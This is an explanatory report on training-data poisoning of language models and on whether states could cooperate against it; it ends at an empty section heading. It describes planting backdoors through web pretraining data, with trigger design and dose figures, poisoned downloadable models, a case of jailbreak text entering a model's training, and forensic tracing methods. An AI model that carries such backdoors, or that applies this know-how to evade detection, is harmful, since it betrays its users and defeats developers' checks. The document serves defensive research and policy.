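# International Cooperation Against Training-Data Poisoning: Prospects and Obstacles

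## What is training-data poisoning, and why does it concern more than one state?

Training-data poisoning means deliberately altering or planting data so that an AI model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The models that matter most here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They learn their behaviour from an enormous number of examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by programmers. Anyone who controls some of those examples therefore gains some control over the model's behaviour.

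Computer scientists worried about training-data poisoning long before diplomats had reason to. Governments have since come to rely on AI models. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting US systems, puts the share of US federal employees who use AI daily or several times a week at 64%. Developers in rival, friendly and neutral countries get much of their training data from the same public sources, so an attack on one country's models can also affect another's. Whether states could agree not to poison each other's training data depends a good deal on how the poisoned data gets into training sets.

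### How data gets into a model

A developer builds a language model in stages, adding new data at each one. The first and by far the largest stage is pre-training, in which the developer gathers text, most of it from the public web, and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. No staff could read that much text, so the developer uses automatic filters to remove spam and junk and trains the model on the rest.

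Developers then fine-tune the model on a far smaller set of worked examples, such as a question with a good answer or the full record of a programming task done well. In the next stage, human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and further training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. For agents, meaning models that run commands and edit files as well as write text, developers often add practice on tasks that a program can mark. Strangers can reach the pre-training stage. An attacker could also corrupt the later examples or ratings, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes access that an ordinary web user lacks.

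Data also reaches a model during use, through retrieval. Many products search the web or a set of files and add what they find to the model's input, alongside the user's question. Someone who plants a false page can corrupt the answer this way, but the model doesn't change, and the effect ends when the page is removed. Poisoned training data continues to affect the model after its author deletes the page. Microsoft describes an intermediate case, "memory poisoning", in which an outsider inserts false facts or instructions into an assistant's saved memory. The effect persists through that memory, while the model's training is unaffected.

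Corrupting a retrieval source is related to training-data poisoning but distinct from it. Outsiders can easily confuse the two because a chatbot may fetch a false article today and a developer may collect the same article for training next year. When a chatbot repeats a planted claim, that therefore does not prove that anyone poisoned its training data.

### Aims and routes

An attacker might want to make a model perform worse. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and expect routine performance tests to catch it fairly easily. A subtler aim is to slant the model's answers on one subject, and their example is a slant toward the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. They rank this as the least worrying way of turning a model to an attacker's purposes, since standard evaluations should reveal it. That seems right for a broad political lean, but evaluators might miss a slant on a single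 border dispute if they didn't think to ask about it.

The remaining aim is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its input. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares this to an instruction to do one particular bad thing on seeing one particular phrase and otherwise act normally. Backdoored models are therefore nicknamed "sleeper agents". Ordinary testing will usually miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

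An attacker can pursue any of these aims by any of several routes. For relations between states, the route matters more than the aim because it largely determines whether the attacker broke into anything, what traces they left, and who else is harmed.

Poisoning by intrusion means breaking into a system, or using an insider, to change training data that is not public. An intelligence service might place someone at a firm that writes fine-tuning examples for a foreign developer, and that person could add a few hundred poisoned ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that such data often comes from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though researchers have studied the practicalities of this less than those of poisoning web data.

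In poisoning by publication, an attacker places material on the open web or in a public resource and waits for developers to collect it, so no break-in is needed. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a single security researcher, known as "Pliny the Liberator", put malicious text in public GitHub repositories, that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them, and that users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. The suspected case that involves a state, the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites, is on a much larger scale. Conventional security helps little because developers bring the poisoned material in themselves. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, observes that access controls and encryption do not deal with poisoned training data, which calls for filtering instead.

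In poisoning by supply, the attacker offers a corrupted dataset or model for others to reuse. Public repositories hold many free models that hobbyists and companies have adapted from other free models, and a government contractor that needs a coding assistant might download one advertised as giving better results. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, built a model of this kind as an experiment. They point out that users cannot read a model's internal numbers the way they can read source code, and that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

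Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that an attacker could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent without poisoned data, by directly editing fewer than ten of its neurons. It adds that advanced AI agents could spot the edits. This is not training-data poisoning. Someone who downloads the model would hardly care about the distinction, but the drafters of an agreement would have to, because a ban that mentioned only data would not cover direct edits.

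Attackers can also combine routes. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives in 2028 who steal the passwords of engineers at a leading US developer and use their access only to learn how the company filters its data. The operatives then flood public code repositories with text that will pass the filters.

### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. This was reassuring, because even a tenth of a percent of a large model's training data comes to hundreds of millions of tokens, which would be hard to insert unnoticed.

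In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. The researchers then checked whether the trained models wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish with it. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents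 made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The result is important but narrower than the headline number suggests. Thirteen billion parameters is small by frontier standards. Gibberish is little more than a nuisance, and the team chose it because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a product. In a side experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

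Hu and colleagues addressed this gap in October 2026. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and automatically marked practice to turn each model into an agent that runs commands. The planted behaviour was dangerous this time, because the trigger was meant to make the agent fetch and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The backdoor survived the later training. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%.

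But 0.1% of that text is about half a million documents. When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the rare-string trigger and a single training run, success fell from 20% of prompts to 1.4%. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to making a model produce gibberish and should not be quoted for hijacking an agent, which on present evidence takes far more poison. However, the steep rise in success with model size suggests that bigger models could be hijacked with less, though no one has published a test at frontier scale.

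These sums hardly matter for the supply route, because a supplier does all the training and can use as much poison as the job takes. Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two small coding models on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. When there were at most a tenth as many poisoned examples as clean ones, the backdoor never worked in code projects that were new to the models. At a quarter it worked 33% to 63% of the time on average, and at a half, which would be far too much to sneak into someone else's data, it worked 84% to 95% of the time. A short round of further training repaired most or all of the damage to the models' ordinary skills but left the backdoor in place. The smaller model even beat its clean original on one of two coding tests, which would give people a reason to download it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a warning published by Microsoft's security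 researchers in November 2026, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

An attacker who publishes poisoned documents still has to get them collected. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the classic work on this problem, describes two ways to do so. The first exploits the fact that many large image datasets were lists of web addresses, which each user had to download afresh. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, and anyone who bought those domains could decide what later users received. By the paper's estimate, 60 dollars would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. The second exploits the copies of its whole text that Wikipedia periodically releases. Volunteers usually undo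 a malicious edit within minutes, but a copy made before then keeps it.

The 60-dollar figure is out of date. It was a price for images, based on 2022 domain prices, and six of the ten datasets studied adopted integrity checks after the researchers warned their maintainers. These checks let a user confirm that a file is the one the maintainer saw. At the time, the team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. The Wikipedia estimate is still a concern. Souly and colleagues report that an attacker might have altered up to 6.5% of the encyclopaedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common open dataset for pre-training. That 0.27% is a larger share than Hu and colleagues used to plant a working backdoor, and they cite July 2026 research which found that planted content can get into realistic web-crawl pipelines.

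### Why poison crosses borders

Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies large parts of the web, both release regular snapshots that anyone can download. Carlini and colleagues explain that this spares people who train large models from crawling the web themselves. A developer in Paris and one in Shenzhen may therefore start from the same file. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much the leading companies' data overlaps, because the companies seldom publish a full list of sources.

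The experiments above give some idea of how much AI development already mixes models, data and tools from different countries. Hu and colleagues, most of them at American and British institutions, trained a Chinese model design, Alibaba's Qwen3, on a public web dataset. Syros and colleagues, at Northeastern University and Microsoft, adapted Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 models and ran them inside coding tools from American companies. In the DeepSeek case, data from an American code-hosting site went into a Chinese model.

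A state that poisons training data by publishing it therefore cannot choose whose models are affected. Its rival's developers can collect the poisoned page, but so can developers in allied countries, neutral countries and the state itself. Supplying a poisoned model gives the attacker little more choice. In the set-up that Syros and colleagues studied, the attacker has no control over the model once it is public and cannot choose who downloads it. Intrusion is the most selective route because it starts with one chosen developer, but that developer may have customers in a hundred countries.

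This probably deters states from causing general degradation or a broad slant, but it is a weaker deterrent against backdoors, because a backdoor can spread everywhere and still activate in very few places. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing one company's name as their trigger, so that the behaviour would appear mainly on that company's machines. Banerjee and Aarne imagine operatives who tune their trigger to the habits of American programmers. A government that planted the poison would also know what to remove from its own country's data, though it could hardly advise its allies to do the same without admitting what it had done.

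Cleanup also requires international work, because the poisoned page may be hosted in one country while the dataset's maintainer works in a second, the developer in a third, and the users live in many countries. Sherman warns that legislatures will find it harder to coordinate cross-border measures against bad practice if one writes rules for "AI data" with a single kind of training data in mind and another covers the whole supply chain.

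States that want to restrain one another can use treaties, norms and confidence-building measures. A treaty legally binds the states that join it. A norm is a shared expectation of how states should behave, and the existing norms for cyberspace are voluntary. A confidence-building measure is less demanding than either. It is a practical step, such as a contact list or advance notice, that lowers the risk of one state misreading another. For a poisoned dataset, two governments could simply exchange phone numbers, so that each knows whom to call if it finds something wrong in a file that developers in both countries use.

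## Have states poisoned training data?

To show that a state had poisoned another country's models, an investigator would have to establish that someone planted material for models to learn from, that developers trained on it, that the training changed what a model does, and that a government was behind the planting. For the Pravda network, the best-documented suspected case, there is good evidence of planting and some evidence that developers collected the material. There is little evidence that training on it changed any model, and investigators have traced the network to a web-design company in Crimea but no further toward the Russian state.

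### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024. Its *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites that produce nothing original and copy in bulk from pro-Russian social media accounts, Russian news agencies and the websites of local institutions. A year later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported 150 domains aimed at 49 countries (*A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated the network's output at 3.6 million articles a year, a figure it considered too low.

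Hardly anyone reads them. According to NewsGuard, the network's main English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, and its Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the intended audience was probably machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist, who told a Moscow round table in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, a US research group, calls the network "almost certainly" an attempt to shape the responses of language models.

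The network's history makes this less clear. VIGINUM traced its first domains to March 2013, nearly a decade before ChatGPT, when the sites covered local news in Russian and Ukrainian towns. They turned to the war the day after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and only later to Western audiences. VIGINUM thought the operators' main aim was to make the war look good, and noted that they worked hard on search rankings. A site with 955 visitors might be aimed at crawlers, but it might also belong to a contractor who is paid by the article. NewsGuard presents the network as an example of Dougan's strategy but does not show that he runs it. The operators almost certainly know by now that AI companies collect web pages, so reaching models is probably one of their aims, though it can't have been the original one.

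VIGINUM found that TigerWeb, a company based in Simferopol in Russian-annexed Crimea, played the major role in creating and administering the Pravda network's sites. Its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, had earlier worked for a regional enterprise under the Crimean government's information ministry. VIGINUM also saw technical similarities with Inforos, a group of websites that the United States attributes to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. From these similarities it hypothesized only that TigerWeb might be working for an unknown client. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) records that the EU sanctioned both TigerWeb and Shevchenko in 2025 for operating the network. A state client is therefore plausible but unproven, although the Russian company's role is well established.

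DFRLab found pages in Common Crawl from Pravda and from Glassbridge, a pro-Beijing network of imitation news sites, and reported further signs that language models had ingested such content. Those pages would still have had to pass each developer's filters before being used for training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes excluding every domain under EU sanctions, including the Pravda sites, and filtering Russian-language data by topic. The team knew of no earlier effort to filter propaganda this way. If that is right, other developers dropped Pravda pages only when their ordinary spam filters happened to catch them.

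A developer who blocks the Pravda network's domains will still collect many pages from other sites that cite them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found links on pages from 919 other sites, and just over 80% of the citations it reviewed presented the Pravda article as credible.

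### Why the audits disagree

The claim that the network has infected Western chatbots rests mainly on NewsGuard's audit of March 2025. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a prompt written to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.22%, and gave no useful answer in the rest. NewsGuard scored an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot repeated the claim while urging caution. Only 56 answers, about 12%, linked to a false Pravda story.

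Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found that chatbots supported a false claim in 21 of 416 answers, or 5%. They asked four chatbots 13 questions on 22 April 2025, running the full set on each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four of the 34 used the link to support the false claim.

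The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" (he didn't ban Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine), and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it and required a yes or a no, followed by an explanation and sources. A chatbot that accepts a false premise in a question may well reject it when asked about it directly. Timing may matter too. The Harvard study took five of its questions from NewsGuard, whose article had discussed all five claims nearly seven weeks earlier. By April, a chatbot that searched the web could find the debunking.

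Alyukov and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the failures that remain. They blame "data voids", meaning subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing, so that a chatbot uses whatever it finds. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, never led to a Pravda citation, but narrow ones did, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a propagandist can fill a void on purpose, but argue that a network trying to do so would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda sites republish everything. That is a fair point about intent, but a network that republishes everything will fill the voids anyway.

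Audits from 2026 have not settled on a number either:

| Audit | How it chose questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each put in three ways, one of them hostile | 450 | 34% repeated the claim, with or without a caution |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 416 | 5% supported a false claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one outlet under EU sanctions | 3,000 | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
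| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, often with a caveat |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions generated from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% aligned with the propaganda |

The Demos figures come from InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the British think tank's work. Demos tested the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an outlet created by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also founded the Wagner mercenary group.

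GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) shows that results depend heavily on what counts as repeating a claim. Mistral Large presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about a third of all its answers. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 28% and about a fifth. The answers were also inconsistent. When GDI asked Mistral's model eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye, a place in Ukraine that GDI says it had not taken, the answers ranged from a flat no to a flat yes.

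*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), an audit by two Princeton researchers, is the best guide to what ordinary users are likely to see because it is by far the largest. The rate dropped further when the questions were about Ukraine in general. GDI's figure is closer to what a propagandist could hope for on a subject that no one else has covered.

None of these percentages separates training-data poisoning from retrieval. NewsGuard wrote of the network infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", although it also discussed training. In the Harvard study, Google's Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 answers that supported falsehoods, yet never cited a Pravda site. That could be a trace of training, but Gemini could also have picked the claims up elsewhere on the web or made mistakes. Its answers to the same question varied far more than the other chatbots' did, which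 looks more like guessing than like repeating something it had learned.

A better test would train two copies of a model, only one of them on the suspect pages, then turn off web search and compare their answers. Researchers have done something close to this with Chinese state media.

### State media in the training data

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues first searched CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models had evidently been trained on such text too. Given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase,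 they produced the expected ending 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they did for ordinary web text.

The team then further pre-trained Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, on this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The effect also spread to other languages. Solomon Messing, a member of the team, later repeated the audits on current models. All of them still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English, and they had memorised far more of the state-media phrases than the older models had.

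This is much stronger evidence than anyone has for Pravda that a government's words have changed how models behave. However, Waight and colleagues do not show that anyone published Chinese state media to influence AI, though they warn that their results give states more reason to try. Chinese state media existed long before language models, and its editors write for people. The comparison between languages is also only suggestive for commercial models, because people who write in Chinese differ from people who write in English in many other ways.

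If negotiators counted state media as poison, they would run into trouble at once. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) identifies 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb, a family of public pre-training datasets. The United States had the most English-language pages, with 15.7 million to Russia's 8.3 million. More than half of the American pages came from outlets that the state-media dataset classes as state-controlled, a result of the 2025 reclassification of the agency that runs Voice of America.

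Li and colleagues also found that state-controlled outlets' share of the state-media pages in English web crawls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharp rise after 2024 happened mostly because independent broadcasters began to block crawlers, rather than because of a state campaign. State media of every kind made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, less than in 2013. The share can be much higher in smaller languages. State media supplies 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and there is little other Uyghur text to offset it when a model is trained.

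### Backdoors and military data

There is much less public evidence on backdoors. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that data poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and opens with four cases: Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour users quickly corrupted in 2016; two research cases, on web-scale datasets and on a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin; and the Pravda network. None is a backdoor that a state put into a deployed model, although such a case would have supported the argument better than any of the four.

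The closest candidate is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) describes research in which R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang or Falun Gong, with the share of dangerous code rising by around 50%. These words look very much like triggers, and the magazine treats the behaviour as deliberate Chinese poisoning. But it also reports the researchers' own suggestion that training the model to uphold "core socialist values" accidentally taught it to associate these subjects with bad things, which would mean there was no attacker.

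The lack of a well-known case is only weak evidence that no state has poisoned training data. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors, a company that found one might prefer to retrain quietly, and an intelligence service that found one might prefer to watch it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has planted a backdoor in a deployed model, and that one such operation in ten would have become public by now. Hearing of none should lower their estimate only to about 47%. Nor is the lack of a known case evidence that a state has secretly succeeded. Many intelligence services can already steal passwords and break into networks, and might reasonably prefer those methods to poisoned data, which may not survive a developer's filters and could take a year to have any effect.

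Military AI is even harder to judge from outside. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) write that the US military uses its Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own AI systems to support decisions. They argue that this reliance on large amounts of data makes corrupting the data a possible military strategy. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* considers covert American use of the method, and suggests that a system trained on contaminated terrain data might misread features of a battlefield. These arguments show that militaries have a motive to poison data, but not that any has done so.

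If an incident did come to light, it might well be the kind of deception armies have always used rather than training-data poisoning. A decoy tank can fool an image classifier, but poisoning changes the model itself, for example through mislabelled pictures of tanks in its training set. Armies don't publish their target libraries, so an attacker would usually need a spy or a break-in to plant such pictures. Both the attacker and the victim would then have strong reasons to keep quiet.

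### Activists, artists and companies

Many people poison training data openly, for reasons unrelated to any government. Nightshade, a tool that a University of Chicago team released in January 2024, lets artists alter their pictures in ways people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on them. If enough altered pictures of dogs get into the training data, an image generator asked for a dog may draw a cat. In the team's tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt how SDXL, a widely used generator, responded to a single prompt. The team wanted to make it more expensive for companies to train on artists' work without permission.

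Other projects target text. Nepenthes, which a pseudonymous programmer released in January 2025, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages and can fill those pages with babble. A year later, a group called Poison Fountain began supplying website owners with subtly faulty material to pass on to AI crawlers. Its organisers said they regarded machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and wanted to damage it. The jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, whose GitHub text ended up in DeepSeek's training data, seems to have had no such cause. Whether planted text entered training and changed a model is better documented for his one-man prank than for the Pravda network.

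Companies have a commercial motive to poison training data. A rival can copy much of a model's skill by training on its answers, which is known as distillation, and in 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. The same year, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published "antidistillation sampling", a method that adjusts a model's choice of words so that its answers remain useful to customers but make poor training material. A company that uses such a method poisons the training data of anyone who copies its model. If the company were American and the copier Chinese, officials in Beijing could find deliberately corrupted data of American origin in a Chinese model's training set, even if no American official had known about it.

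An investigator who finds corrupt text in a crawl can no longer assume that a hostile government is the most likely source, because hobbyists produce similar text and give away the tools. A government could hide its role by using those tools or by adding its own material to a volunteer project. Motive is of limited help in identifying the source, since an activist who hates AI companies and a state that wants to weaken a rival's AI industry would both welcome damage to the same model. A narrow backdoor aimed at one ministry's software would point more clearly to a government, but investigators are also least likely to find that kind of poison.

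## Can a poisoning attack be traced to a state?

Investigators can sometimes trace a model's bad behaviour to particular training data, and trace that data to whoever planted it. Linking that person to a government is harder and requires evidence from outside the model. To blame a state, investigators would have to show that the misbehaviour was intended, that particular data caused it, that one operator planted that data, that the operator belongs to an organisation, and that a state directed the organisation. Each finding depends on the earlier ones, so the uncertainty accumulates.

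In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a language model to read referral letters and sort emergency patients by urgency. After a year, doctors notice that the model keeps rating patients from one military clinic as routine, including some with clear signs of a heart attack. The supplier had built the product on a model pre-trained on public web pages. Investigators come to suspect that about 400 of those pages, spread over 30 health-advice sites, poisoned the model, and that a foreign government was behind them.

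### Design or accident?

The investigators would probably start by giving the model pairs of letters that differ only in the clinic's name. If "urgent" changes to "routine" whenever the name appears, over hundreds of pairs, they can rule out chance, but the pattern could still be an accident. The clinic may mostly send minor cases, and the model may have learned from genuine records that its patients can usually wait. The insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 writes when prompts mention subjects like Tibet could likewise be deliberate or accidental.

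Bad behaviour is even harder to judge when no clear trigger turns it on and off. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a 2028 scenario in which the poisoned coding agent adds security flaws to American software at a rate within the normal range for AI-written code, and the company takes nine months to discover the cause.

Harmless data can also make a model dangerous. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data weakened models' safety training. In one of them, 100 innocuous examples, picked for their effect on the model, raised the success rate of attempts to get round its safeguards to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The damaging examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions, and nobody had planted them. Tracing dangerous behaviour to a handful of examples therefore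 does not show that anyone intended it.

If nobody knows the trigger, investigators can scan the model for one. For each answer the model can give, Neural Cleanse, a scanner for image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that will produce that answer when applied to any picture. If one answer needs a far smaller change than the others, that change is probably a planted trigger. Investigators can then look for training pictures that affect the model in a similar way.

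In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tested scanning for triggers on five backdoored models. It worked well on the three whose triggers were digital patterns added to a picture. It found none when the trigger was a real pair of glasses worn by the people in the photographs, or a pattern spread over 128 features of a software file. A scan that finds no trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

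Language models are harder to scan because they have no fixed list of answers to try. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and Microsoft's 2026 scanner gets the model to reproduce some of that text. Investigators could then search for the text in the training data. But the scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a model that a company offers only as an online service.

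### Which data caused it?

When investigators know the trigger and have the training data, the most useful tool may be an ordinary text search. If the trigger is a rare string of characters, the search would find the poisoned documents. If it is the clinic's name, the search would also return thousands of harmless pages, and investigators would have to work out which ones taught the model to send heart-attack patients to the back of the queue.

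Influence methods estimate which training examples led to a bad output. During training, each example nudges the model's parameters in some direction, and the gradient describes that nudge. An influence method computes the gradient for every training example and for the bad output, then ranks the examples by how closely their nudges match the one that would make the bad output more likely. The classic version, the influence function, also corrects for the curvature of the model's error to estimate how the output would have changed without the example, but this correction takes a lot of computation. When Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on a poisoned model trained on 50,000 small pictures, both precision (the share of flagged items that were poison) and recall (the share of the poison that was flagged) were below 69%. On a dataset of 1.3 million pictures, the computation had not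 finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

They blamed the poor accuracy on the fact that poison works as a group. A few hundred poisoned examples can change a model's behaviour although each one contributes very little. Shan and colleagues, from the University of Chicago laboratory that later released Nightshade, therefore built a traceback that looks for guilty groups. It needs one observed error, the model and the complete training set, and it works like this:

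1. For every training example, estimate how the model's parameters would shift if the model had not learned from it. Examples with similar effects end up close together.
2. Split the examples into two clusters.
3. Make a copy of the model "forget" one cluster, by training it to give every answer equal probability on those examples while keeping its normal answers on all the others.
4. Replay the attack on the copy. If the copy is at least as confident of the wrong answer as the original was, the forgotten cluster was innocent, so discard it.
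5. Repeat with the remaining examples until there is nothing more to discard. Whatever is left is the poison.

The comparison in step 4 uses the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the attacker's chosen answer. A lower loss therefore means a higher probability. In one test, the original model's average loss was 0.09, or a probability of about 91%. When a copy forgot an innocent cluster, the loss fell to 0.02, or 98%, because poison then made up a larger share of the data it retained. When a copy forgot the poisoned cluster, the loss rose to 6.91, or 0.1%.

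The traceback achieved at least 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall across nine combinations of attack and dataset. The largest dataset had 2.6 million pictures. The largest search took about three and a half hours on one machine. Attackers who disguised their poison as ordinary data mostly weakened their own attacks. In one test, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28%, while the traceback's precision was still 96%.

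The method also helps to tell poisoning from ordinary error. An ordinary mistake depends on the training data as a whole, so making the model forget either cluster will change it, and the search stops without identifying any data as the cause. Shan and colleagues tried this on hundreds of errors not caused by poisoning and got no false alarms. The method would presumably still flag a batch of pictures that a careless contractor had mislabelled, since it measures the data's effect on the model, not anyone's intent.

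These results are impressive, but they come from classifiers, and in the image backdoor tests a tenth of the training data was poisoned. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in a language model still worked occasionally when only one document in 200,000 was poisoned.

The best recent results on language models come from fine-tuning, where there is much less data to search. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces bad outputs through a model's internal representations instead of its parameters. In a test on 5,000 instruction examples, 5% of them poisoned, the method identified the poisoned examples with close to 100% precision. Gradient-based methods did badly on the same test because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

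Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, looked for far sparser poison, usually 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. Their tool, CodeTracer, starts from a user's report that a coding model has suggested dangerous code. A second language model writes a structured description of the flaw, a search retrieves the training files with the most similar code, and the second model then judges whether each of those files contains the same flaw. The team reports high accuracy and few false identifications across ten kinds of attack. The approach suits code because poisoned code usually resembles the dangerous code the model later suggests. But a file can contain the same flaw without having caused the suggestion, so CodeTracer might well flag an innocent programmer who had made the same mistake. The tool also works only if the developer has kept the fine-tuning files.

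Gao and colleagues ruled out gradient methods partly because developers do not store gradients during training. That objection was much weaker by October 2026, because Reddy and colleagues had computed fresh gradients for all 939,343 examples in a fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight processors. They did this by dropping the curvature correction and using only the last four blocks of the network. At that speed, the same processors would take about three weeks to process a pre-training set of half a billion documents of similar length. Hershkovitz calls forensic attribution "immature and costly", though its cost is falling fast.

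Accuracy is now the bigger problem. Reddy and colleagues also took two models that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code, and tested whether gradients could trace their harmful answers back to that code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other, where chance would give 50%. This was a hard test, because the secure and insecure examples were closely matched and the harmful answers had nothing to do with programming. But if a method with the better score had to find a few hundred poisoned examples in a dataset of 939,343, the typical poisoned example would rank below about 127,000 clean ones. That ranking would help investigators decide where to look first, but it would be much too unreliable to support an accusation.

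In the hospital case, the most convincing test would be to retrain the model without the 400 pages. Repeating all of pre-training would usually cost too much, so the investigators might train two smaller models, one with the pages and one without. If only the first underrates the clinic's patients, the pages can cause the behaviour, though they may not have caused it in the original model. Both tests depend on the developer having kept its training data. A public archive may show that a page existed on a certain date, but not that it passed this developer's filters and went into this model. If the developer deleted the crawl after training, investigators may never learn whether the pages were used.

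### What the operator leaves behind

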